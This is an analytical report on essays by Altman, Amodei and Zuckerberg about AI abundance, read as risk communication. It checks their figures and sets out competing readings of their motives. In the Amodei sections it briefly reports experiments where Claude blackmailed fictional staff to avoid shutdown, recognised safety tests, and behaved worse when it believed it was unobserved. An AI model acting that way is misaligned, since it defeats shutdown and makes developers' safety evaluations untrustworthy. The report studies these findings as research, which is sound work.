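# AI company leaders' essays on abundance, 2024 to 2025, as risk communication

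## The essays and the terms needed to read them

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the heads of three American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, published six essays about the good that very capable AI will do. They described cures for most diseases, cheap and plentiful energy, and a personal AI for everyone. In this report, an "abundance essay" is a public text by the head of an AI company that is mainly about the benefits very capable AI will bring. Altman and Amodei had also signed a public warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. So the essays bear on risk as well, whether or not the three men meant them to. A reader who learns from the head of an AI company that the 2030s will be wonderful also picks up some idea of how worried to be.

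OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which Altman (2025) said had more than 300 million weekly users at the start of that year. Anthropic makes a rival chatbot, Claude. Fortune (2024) described Amodei as a former OpenAI vice president who left in 2021 to start Anthropic, and as one of the AI executives who openly warn of rogue models and bad actors. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops its own AI models. Zuckerberg hopes to bring these models to billions of people through Meta's products, including glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

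The first of the six essays was Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, highlighted Altman's sentence saying that superintelligence was possible within a few thousand days. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and both Altman and Zuckerberg favour the word. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published less than three weeks after Altman's essay, uses his own term, "powerful AI", meaning a system that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies.

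The essays vary widely in length. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* put Amodei's at 14,000 words, while Altman's last essay has only about 360. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, by Zuckerberg, has 616. *The Intelligence Age* fills five printed pages in Altman and Grosser (2024), a copy in which the artist Ben Grosser blacked out most of the text.

| Essay | Author and company | Date | Length | Where it appeared | Main promise |
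|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | Altman, OpenAI | 23 September 2024 | five printed pages | Altman's personal site | Shared prosperity, with superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei, Anthropic | 11 October 2024 | about 14,000 words | Amodei's personal site | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI |
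| *Three Observations* | Altman, OpenAI | 9 February 2025 | about 1,230 words | Altman's blog | By 2035 anyone can command the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025 |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman, OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | about 1,740 words | Altman's blog | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s |
| *Personal Superintelligence* | Zuckerberg, Meta | 30 July 2025 | 616 words | Meta's website | Everyone gets a superintelligence that serves their own goals |
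| *Abundant Intelligence* | Altman, OpenAI | 23 September 2025 | about 360 words | Altman's blog | A gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and perhaps a cure for cancer |

Five of the six essays appeared on personal sites, but Altman seems to speak for OpenAI as well as himself in *Three Observations*. He opens with the company's mission and says in a closing footnote that his use of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across many fields) does not alter its contract with Microsoft. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

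### The forerunners of 2021 and 2023

Before ChatGPT existed, Altman (2021) had already written an essay of this kind, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero and create "phenomenal wealth". Moore's law is the pattern in which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years, and Altman wanted housing, education and food to get cheaper in the same way. He focused on the economic danger that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

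As a remedy, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year it would tax companies above a certain valuation at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment from the fund, which Altman estimated at about $13,500 after a decade. He discussed the plan with a tax expert in GovAI's webinar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. The people Altman thanked for reading drafts included Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders.

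Two years later Altman was writing about a different danger. On 22 May 2023 he and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Because of the "possibility of existential risk", meaning a danger to humanity's survival or future, they wanted three things:

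- coordination among the leading developers, perhaps including a limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year
- an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit the largest projects
- research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open problem

They also asked that governments leave models below a high capability threshold free of licences and audits of this kind.

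Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. The list of notable signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and several senior people from OpenAI, including Sutskever.

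Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, as the press release pointedly noted and Fortune (2023) also reported. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of that Turing Award, had not signed either. His absence seems deliberate, judging by a tweet quoted in Mobile World Live, in which he said that AI researchers mostly responded to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming". This matters when comparing essays that leave out extinction, because Altman and Amodei have publicly endorsed concern about that risk and Zuckerberg has not.

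In 2023, Altman and his co-authors gave two reasons for building something that they thought might end humanity. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought that stopping it would require something like global surveillance, which might fail anyway. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he focuses on risks because they are all that stands between us and a very good future. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted a less flattering explanation from its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI helps an executive like Altman to market it. Both the promise and the warning depend on the technology being enormously powerful, so a person can consistently believe both, and an investor could find either one attractive.

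### Terms

Risk communication means telling people about a danger, how likely and how bad it is, and what can be done about it. Altman does some of this in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he writes that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.) He proposes solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he does not say how likely the harm is.

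The dangers fall into two groups, and critics of the essays disagree about which deserves attention. Catastrophic risk is the danger that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as harm to workers, mistaken judgments about people by automated systems, and the effects of its energy use.

A frame is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, which suggests what the problem is and what should be done about it. Zuckerberg ends his letter by asking whether superintelligence will be a tool for personal empowerment or a force for "replacing large swaths of society". Framed this way, the danger comes from other companies that want to automate all valuable work, and Meta's product is the solution. The question does not cover loss of human control, though that might be among the "novel safety concerns" that Zuckerberg mentions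 but does not specify.

A vested interest is a speaker's stake, in money or power, in being believed. Altman is open about his in *Abundant Intelligence*, where he asks for a vast expansion of computing power and calls it "the literal key to increasing revenue". His claims may still be true, but he would have a reason to make them even if they were false, so his making them is weaker evidence that they are true.

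Hype means claims for a technology that are stronger than the evidence supports, made in a way that attracts money or attention. Such claims may still turn out to be true. The third of Altman's *Three Observations* arguably fits this definition. The first observation is that an AI model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, and Altman supports it with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between resources and performance. The second is that the cost of using AI falls about tenfold a year, and he cites a drop of about 150 times in the price of OpenAI's models between early 2023 and mid-2024. The third is that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He gives no figures for this claim, yet he concludes from it that exponentially growing investment need not stop soon.

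A two-sided message includes points against the speaker's own case, whether or not the speaker answers them. When Amodei turns from medicine to politics, he admits that he sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy and peace, then answers the point with a plan for democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI. A two-sided message is not necessarily balanced, and Amodei tells his readers at the start that he is describing a world in which everything goes right.

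Researchers who study fear appeals, which are messages meant to change behaviour by frightening people, have generally found that a threat moves people to act mainly when they also believe that something can be done and that they can do it themselves. Without that belief, people may deny the threat or avoid the subject, although researchers dispute how often this happens. Amodei similarly writes that fear is not enough and "we need hope as well".

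The essays only partly match the research, which concerns belief in a remedy for the danger, while a picture of cured diseases gives readers a reason to want the future. Amodei comes closer to the research when he writes that the risks "are not predetermined" and that our actions can change them. On this view, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, was right to recommend the later essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

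### Four readings

Readers have interpreted the essays in at least four ways. The simplest interpretation is that the leaders mean what they write. McKay wrote in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* that others had called Altman's post a victory lap or speculation, but "I call it conviction." Amodei says he offers his predictions "earnestly and sincerely".

Another reading is that the essays are safety communication that adds hope to fear. Amodei describes his own essay this way, and the description fits him better than the other leaders because he had spent years talking mainly about risk. He gives reasons for having kept quiet about the benefits, including that AI companies that praise AI can "come off like propagandists" and that too much "talking your book" (promoting one's own investments) is bad for the soul.

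The third reading is that the essays are marketing, and the evidence people cite is mostly timing. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI’s Promise* (2024) observed, citing The Verge, that Amodei's post came out just as Anthropic was looking to raise $7 billion, and Quartz made the same connection. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman had written *The Intelligence Age* to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. I think timing alone is weak evidence, because these companies raise money so often that almost anything they publish will appear near a funding round. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* is better evidence, because it used the phrase Altman had coined in his essay to explain the company's first television advertisement, which ran during the Super Bowl.

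Lastly, the essays may be lobbying, meaning attempts to get governments to act in the companies' favour. The Los Angeles Times reported this suspicion about the extinction statement in 2023, because social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and were then included in discussions when legislators wrote the laws. The later essays contain different requests. Amodei wants democracies to secure the AI supply chain and to block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. Altman wants to build a lot of infrastructure in the United States and warns that other countries are building chip factories and power supply much faster.

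All four can be true of one text. An executive may believe in a cure for cancer, hope that the prospect will make people take the risks seriously, and publish with legislators in mind during a week that suits his investors. Some admirers accept this. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace,’* a warm review on a site for lawyers, grants that "money, fame, and power, of course" played a part, and rejects only the view that Amodei's essay was nothing but a sales pitch. The useful question is then how much each motive explains, and different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of it.

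Risk placement means where in a text dangers appear, how much room they get, which ones the author names and what remedy he offers. Readers can see this in the wording of the essays, but they can't tell from the wording why he chose to write that way. News reports and critics' replies show which message reached people. Critics sometimes notice what an author left out, but a journalist's suspicion doesn't prove intent. Source credibility means how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be, and experiments and surveys can measure it. An experiment with another speaker applies to Altman or Amodei only by analogy.

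When a phrase from an essay appears in a policy document, someone in government probably found it useful, but that person may have taken it from a source the essay also drew on, or may already have wanted the policy. Dated predictions are easier to judge because readers can check on the date whether they came true. The outcome still doesn't show whether a forecaster was honest, since an honest forecast can be wrong and a sales pitch can turn out right by luck.

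The companies' actions are the best evidence of motive, because a statement may be cheap talk, which carries no penalty if false, while an action may be a costly signal, which would be expensive to fake. Amodei appealed to this difference in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that Anthropic had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value. An outsider would still want to know how large that expense was relative to the rest of the company's budget, and what Anthropic gained from a reputation for safety in the meantime.

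## Amodei on benefits in 2024 and on risks in 2026

By October 2024 Amodei had a reputation as a pessimist, and he starts *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic seldom talk about AI's potential benefits. He gives four reasons. He thinks talking about the risks does more good, because people can still change them, while market forces will bring many of the benefits whatever anyone writes. He fears sounding like a propagandist. He dislikes grandiosity, particularly in company heads who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. And he wants to avoid the trappings of science fiction, such as uploaded minds and space exploration, because they make the subject feel unreal.

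Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", warns against grandiosity and science fiction in writing about AI, but doesn't entirely avoid them. Near the end he retells the plot of an Iain M. Banks novel, admitting in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule, and he predicts that many people will be moved to tears if it all comes true. He also argues that work on risks has more leverage because markets will deliver most benefits anyway. This creates a deeper problem, since it implies that an essay on benefits should achieve very little. His answer is that people need hope as well as fear. That answer works best for benefits that markets won't provide on their own, such as medicine for poor countries or stronger democracies, though he is less sure about those.

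### How more intelligence would speed up science

Amodei describes the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. The system he imagines is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can do anything a remote employee can do with a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase he has kept using.

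Some people expect such a system to transform the world within days, and others expect it to add very little, because data and social habits set the pace. Amodei thinks both groups are wrong and borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, and he wants people to estimate these "marginal returns to intelligence" task by task. He lists five limits:

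- The outside world has its own speed, so an experiment on living cells takes days or weeks however clever the scientist.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superb forecaster can see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, the rules for clinical trials and their unwillingness to change habits.
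- Physical laws forbid some things outright, such as travelling faster than light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits in time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. He considers only the laws of physics absolute.

Amodei works the idea out most carefully for biology. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few researchers often make several of them, and successful projects often start small and unpromising. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, a huge number of AI scientists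 could pursue them at once. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts it could produce a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei makes an argument with steps that a biologist can dispute. Its weakness is that he reasons from discoveries that worked. Researchers in the 1990s had no easy way to distinguish CRISPR, which now looks like a missed opportunity, from the bacterial oddities that led nowhere. An AI scientist would face the same difficulty and would need slow experiments to resolve it.

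Amodei has a good reply to the objection that clinical trials will hold back medical progress. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need enormous studies to detect any effect. A drug that works very well gets through faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. He predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, probable cures for most mental illness and, more tentatively, a human lifespan of about 150 years.

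### Checking the arithmetic

Amodei's main figure of 50 to 100 years of progress comes from multiplying the usual rate of discovery by ten and sustaining it for 5 to 10 years. However, the tenfold rate applies only to major discoveries. If they account for half of all progress and the rest of biology continues at today's pace, the overall speed-up is 5.5 times, which gives about 28 to 55 years. His figure therefore depends as much on his assumption that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries as it does on the tenfold rate.

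Amodei's figures for cancer fit together less well. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, concludes that humanity is on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and suggests that reductions of 95% or more seem possible. A steady 2% annual fall compounds to about 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and would take roughly 148 years to reach 95%. The trend therefore supports "most", at least for deaths, but a 95% reduction would require AI to deliver more than a century of progress at the current rate. He also applies the 95% figure to new cases, but falling death rates are weak evidence about those, because better treatment can save patients without preventing the disease.

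The economic figures require the most generous reading. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Better economic decisions made with AI would contribute 10%, matching the growth several East Asian countries achieved in the late twentieth century, and the spread of new technology would contribute the other 10%. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a head to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per head is about $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years even if the 20% is growth per person. If it refers to the whole economy, as he writes, income per head would reach only about $9,700 after ten years, because Africa's population grows by around 2.5% a year.

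Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, where he puts income at $75,000 per person. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by about 6.2, so a country would have to start at roughly $12,000 to reach that level. One that starts at $5,000 would reach $31,000, which would be a wonderful result but less than half of what he promises.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei referred back to this passage and wrote that he had suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. He did not mention that the 20% had been a dream for poor countries, and he then discussed growth at that rate in an economy where single individuals own a noticeable fraction of national income. A reader who saw the figure only in the 2026 essay would take it for a general forecast.

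### Where the dangers come back

Amodei mentions risk in the first sentence of the 2024 essay and sets it aside in the second paragraph, where he says he will imagine that "everything goes right". He leaves out most catastrophic risk after that. In a parenthesis, he remarks that if AI doesn't share human aims, "we're back to talking about risks". In a footnote, he says he expects powerful AI to help build even more powerful AI, but predicts a modest effect. He doesn't discuss biological weapons, even though he promises the most from biology.

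The dangers that Amodei does return to concern who gets the benefits and who holds power. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if rich countries raced ahead while poor ones stood still, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also worries that some people will refuse the new technology, as some refuse vaccines. If those least able to make good decisions turn down tools that would improve their judgment, they could fall further behind and become a "dystopian underclass". He rejects coercion and hopes that better public understanding of science will help. This danger is a convenient one for the head of an AI company to worry about, because it comes from people refusing the product, but the comparison with vaccines shows that it isn't imaginary.

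Amodei gives the most space to authoritarian power. AI could give dictators much better surveillance and propaganda, and he proposes what he calls an "entente strategy", after the title of a paper then forthcoming from the research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, keep its adversaries short of chips, scale up quickly and use the resulting lead to build military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it, much as the American programme Atoms for Peace offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until their best option was to give up the contest and take the benefits. Amodei hopes this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

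The entente plan requires speed, and the main drawback of speed is that developers have less time to make their systems safe. Amodei leaves out that drawback by assuming that everything goes right, so the plan looks less risky than it would in an essay about both benefits and risks. People who work on catastrophic risk later objected to the plan more than to any other part of the essay.

Amodei becomes less confident as he moves from science to economics and politics. He calls the compressed century of biology his "basic prediction", but he is hopeful rather than confident about growth in poor countries. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely", and that his ideas for fairer courts and better public services may be unrealistically utopian. He says his section on work is short because he lacks clear answers. He argues that people will do well for a while,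 because if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and expands to employ almost everyone. Eventually, he expects, AI will become so cheap and capable that this stops being true, and society will need a new kind of economy. He suggests a universal basic income as a small part of the answer.

These admissions count in his favour, but news reports and summaries rarely convey how confident a writer is in each claim, and they are much more likely to mention the cures.

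### What he published next

In 2024 Amodei also wrote that he and Anthropic would probably go on talking "a lot about risks". The only three later pieces listed on his website, two short posts from 2025 and a long essay from January 2026, are all mainly about dangers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models in some respects, at lower cost. Some people took this as proof that restricting chip sales to China had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the restrictions had become "even more existentially important". 404 Media reported that he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips, which American companies would certainly have. If China got them too, he expected a world with two AI powers. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export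 Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes him as adding that China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and so take "a commanding lead on the global stage".

This is risk communication, with a named danger and a remedy. It is also weak evidence that Amodei puts safety ahead of business, because the remedy would hold back a competitor. He declined to discuss whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his.

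Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, is closer to what readers would have expected from him. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally. Developers train models rather than programming them line by line, so they can't say exactly why a model picks one word over another. He traces many of the risks to this ignorance. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive them, and they can't find every trick that gets it to reveal dangerous knowledge. This ignorance also makes the risks hard to prove. He admits that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he sympathises both with people who find the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who find them laughable.

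Anthropic's researchers had made some progress. They found that most individual artificial neurons mix many concepts together, and used a signal-processing technique to identify more than 30 million separate concepts in one mid-sized model, which may contain a billion or more. They could also follow simple chains of reasoning. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's representation of Dallas activates its representation of Texas, and then that of Austin. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of these tools.

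Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults. He bets that researchers will have it within 5 to 10 years, by 2030 to 2035. Yet he thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how such systems work. He proposes more research, light rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls that would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. By his own dates this isn't enough, because if powerful AI comes in 2027 and the scan in 2030, a two-year delay still leaves a year without the scan. He offers nothing to cover that year except Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He discloses a commercial interest, telling competitors that Anthropic will try to use interpretability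 to win customers who need explanations for decisions.

A month later he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and that companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" it. The Daily Beast's *Tech Billionaire Warns About Looming Jobs Apocalypse That Americans Are Ignoring* quoted him saying that the producers of the technology had a duty to be honest. He repeated the warning that September, according to Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025). His 2024 essay had instead said that the part of a job that AI can't do would keep almost everyone employed in the short term.

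Amodei's emphasis has since moved again. In May 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was "changing the narrative". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in American unemployment caused by AI. This finding doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030. But Anthropic employs an economist who publicly complicates its chief executive's most famous warning, which would be odd if the warning were only a sales pitch.

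### The Adolescence of Technology

Amodei warned in his earlier essay against talking about AI's benefits like a prophet. In his January 2026 essay, he gives a parallel warning against "doomerism", by which he means treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word, then asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser in about 2027, when a country of 50 million people appears. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and can take ten actions for every one of ours. He names five things to worry about.

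| Amodei's name for the risk | What could happen | Main remedies he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | AI systems turn on people, perhaps because of a destructive personality formed in training | Training on a written set of values, interpretability, monitoring, laws requiring disclosure |
| Misuse for destruction | An unskilled person gets step-by-step help with a biological weapon | Filters on what models will output, disclosure laws and then narrower ones, gene-order screening, vaccines and cleaner air |
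| Misuse for seizing power | A state or company uses drones, surveillance and propaganda to take lasting control | No chips for the Chinese state, AI for democratic armies, strict limits at home, an international taboo |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, and fortunes big enough to control governments | Better data on jobs, reassigning staff, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Reckless changes to human biology, dependence on AI, loss of purpose | Trustworthy AI that helps people foresee problems |

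Amodei takes a middle position on AI autonomy. According to the classic argument, AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He doesn't accept this as proof of doom because it assumes an AI that pursues one narrow aim, while real models, he says, pick up a mix of humanlike personalities from their training text. But he warns that some of those personalities could be paranoid or violent, and that a capable, persistent system nobody can fully control is dangerous whether or not it seeks power.

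Amodei's evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and other companies' models often did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This last finding undermines the tests Anthropic relies on before releasing a product. Executives gain little by volunteering such facts, so the passage is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than general warnings would be.

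Some readers who fear AI more than Amodei does were unimpressed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi called parts of Amodei's account of their views a clear strawman, and complained that "autonomy risks" is a soft name for AI taking over and everyone dying. The name is mild, although Amodei does write about AI exterminating humanity in the section on those risks.

Amodei's argument about biological weapons is the clearest in the essay. He says that the people able to release a plague have so far mostly been highly trained scientists with good careers and no wish to do it, while people who want to kill at random have lacked the skill. A patient AI tutor could give them that skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company responded with filters that block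 such help. These filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which makes them a costly signal, unlike an essay, though the figure is Anthropic's own.

In the section on power, Amodei returns to the entente. He still wants to deny China chips and arm democracies with AI, but he worries more than he did in 2024 that democracies could abuse it. He compares them to an immune system that can attack the body it protects. Because AI needs so few human operators, a government could turn it on its own citizens without many people having to agree. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He lists the potential culprits as the Chinese Communist Party, democracies, other states with large datacenters, and AI companies, and he concedes that including AI companies is awkward for him.

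Amodei never says how likely any of these risks is. He writes that nothing in the essay should "communicate certainty or even likelihood", though he later says the odds of overcoming the risks are good. This is a gap in his risk communication, though perhaps nobody can honestly give a probability. Without one, readers cannot judge whether his remedies are large enough. He deliberately keeps them small, proposing disclosure laws now and stronger rules if stronger evidence appears. He calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He writes that denying them chips might buy a few years and allow "a slight moderation" in pace. He went further in September 2026, when he called for coordination across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

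### Reading one essay without the other

Several things that Amodei presents as benefits in the 2024 essay reappear as dangers in the one he published fifteen months later. In 2024 he looks forward to an AI coach that studies a person's interactions and helps them become the best version of themselves. In 2026 he fears an AI that watches people's every move and tells them what to do and say, giving them a good life without freedom. Both essays describe an underclass, but in the first it consists of people who refuse AI's benefits, and in the second of people whose work AI has taken over. AI that builds better AI appears in a footnote in 2024. In the introduction to the 2026 essay, he says this process has already begun at Anthropic and may run without human help in one or two years.

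A reader of the 2024 essay alone would learn that Amodei takes risk seriously, but very little about what the risks are. The unexplained warnings might even make that reader trust the essay's promises more. The lawyer's review at EDRM praised Amodei's hopeful vision, then remarked that progress never comes from a "cynical focus on everything that can go wrong". e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, which looks like another version of the same review, recommends him as a scientist known for highlighting risks and "not a salesman like Sam Altman". One enthusiastic reader proves nothing about the public, but this one took Amodei's reputation for caution as a reason to believe his hopeful predictions, and then used those predictions as a reason to dwell less on the risks.

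Someone who reads only the 2026 essay gets a fairer picture than someone who reads only the 2024 one, because Amodei often refers to the earlier essay and describes a "hugely better world" after the danger has passed. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* treated the two as a sequence, an optimistic blueprint followed by a more sober analysis, but nobody could read them that way until the second appeared in January 2026. Splitting the subject let Amodei cover each half at length, and few people would have read a single essay of 34,000 words. But the 2024 essay could have explained in a page that the AI he expects to cure diseases might also help someone create a disease.

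## Altman's essays from The Intelligence Age to Abundant Intelligence

Amodei published his essay on AI's benefits fifteen months before his long essay on its dangers. Altman wrote about the dangers first, in two blog posts in 2015, before OpenAI existed, on the risk that superhuman AI would wipe people out. He thanked Amodei "especially" for reading the drafts. His four abundance essays came about a decade later, and a reader of only those would hardly guess that he had written the earlier posts.

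### What Altman had written before

Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine might destroy people out of indifference rather than malice while pursuing some other goal, since most goals take resources that people are using. He compared this to people washing their hands to get rid of bacteria they bear no ill will. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", although he allowed that it might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

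His second post, which a LessWrong user copied in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, called for governments to regulate the technology, in America through a new agency. Companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person might have to approve each round of self-improvement. He admitted that nobody knew how to build some of the safeguards he wanted. He dismissed the worry that rules would hand the lead to another country, because a little regulation was unlikely to cancel America's head start. He wrote that AI might solve many of humanity's problems, but "in my opinion it is not the default case".

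One commenter on the repost pointed out that Altman had no personal stake in AGI at the time. That makes the posts good evidence of what he believed in 2015, though he may have changed his mind since.

By 2023 Altman was running the company behind ChatGPT and still talked in much the same way. In January, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and said he could clearly see the danger of accidental misuse. Shin (2023) quotes this remark alongside a half-joking one, that AI would probably end the world "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

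A month later, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that AGI could increase abundance and speed up the world economy, but could also do "grievous harm" if it were misaligned. Some people in the field thought such risks were imaginary, he wrote, but OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He wanted independent audits before companies released new systems, and he thought the leading developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. He preferred a slow "takeoff" from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and expected developers would have to agree to slow down at critical moments. That May, The New York Times reported that he also supported rules requiring the makers of large, advanced models to register.

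Altman had given up one of his old fears before he wrote any of the abundance essays. In the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* he recalled worrying as a younger man that AI would colonise the universe and leave humans behind in the solar system, like animals in a nature reserve. "And that now strikes me as so naive," he said. But he also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he can't have thought all fears about AI were naive.

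### The Intelligence Age, September 2024

In *The Intelligence Age*, which appears in full in Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文*, Altman explains the recent history of AI by saying that deep learning worked, that it got predictably better with scale, and that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Deep learning means training large networks of artificial neurons on data until they pick up its patterns. Altman describes it as an algorithm that can learn the rules behind any kind of data, and says it helps people solve hard problems better as it gets more computing power and data.

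In "The Intelligence Age", Altman argues that people today can do more than their ancestors because each generation adds to a "scaffolding" of knowledge and institutions, and that AI will add to it too. He expects AI assistants to soon take over tasks such as coordinating someone's medical care. Eventually, he writes, everyone will have a team of virtual experts, and children will have tutors in any subject and language. Later, AI will help build better AI and speed up all of science. Everyone's life could then be better than anyone's is now, and people would get used to triumphs such as fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering "all of physics".

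The first step in Altman's argument, that AI will improve with scale, has the most evidence behind it, since models had done so for years. The weakest step is from better AI to better lives around the world, which he asserts in a single sentence. He writes that it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge, because deep learning works and "we will solve the remaining problems". In 2015, he had counted a threat to human survival among the problems AI posed.

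In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), Altman warns most about a shortage of computing power. He argues that if companies don't build enough of the chips and energy supply AI needs, AI will become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people". His remedy is to build much more computing power so that it becomes cheap and plentiful. Siegler described the essay as a plea wrapped in grandiose and vague promises.

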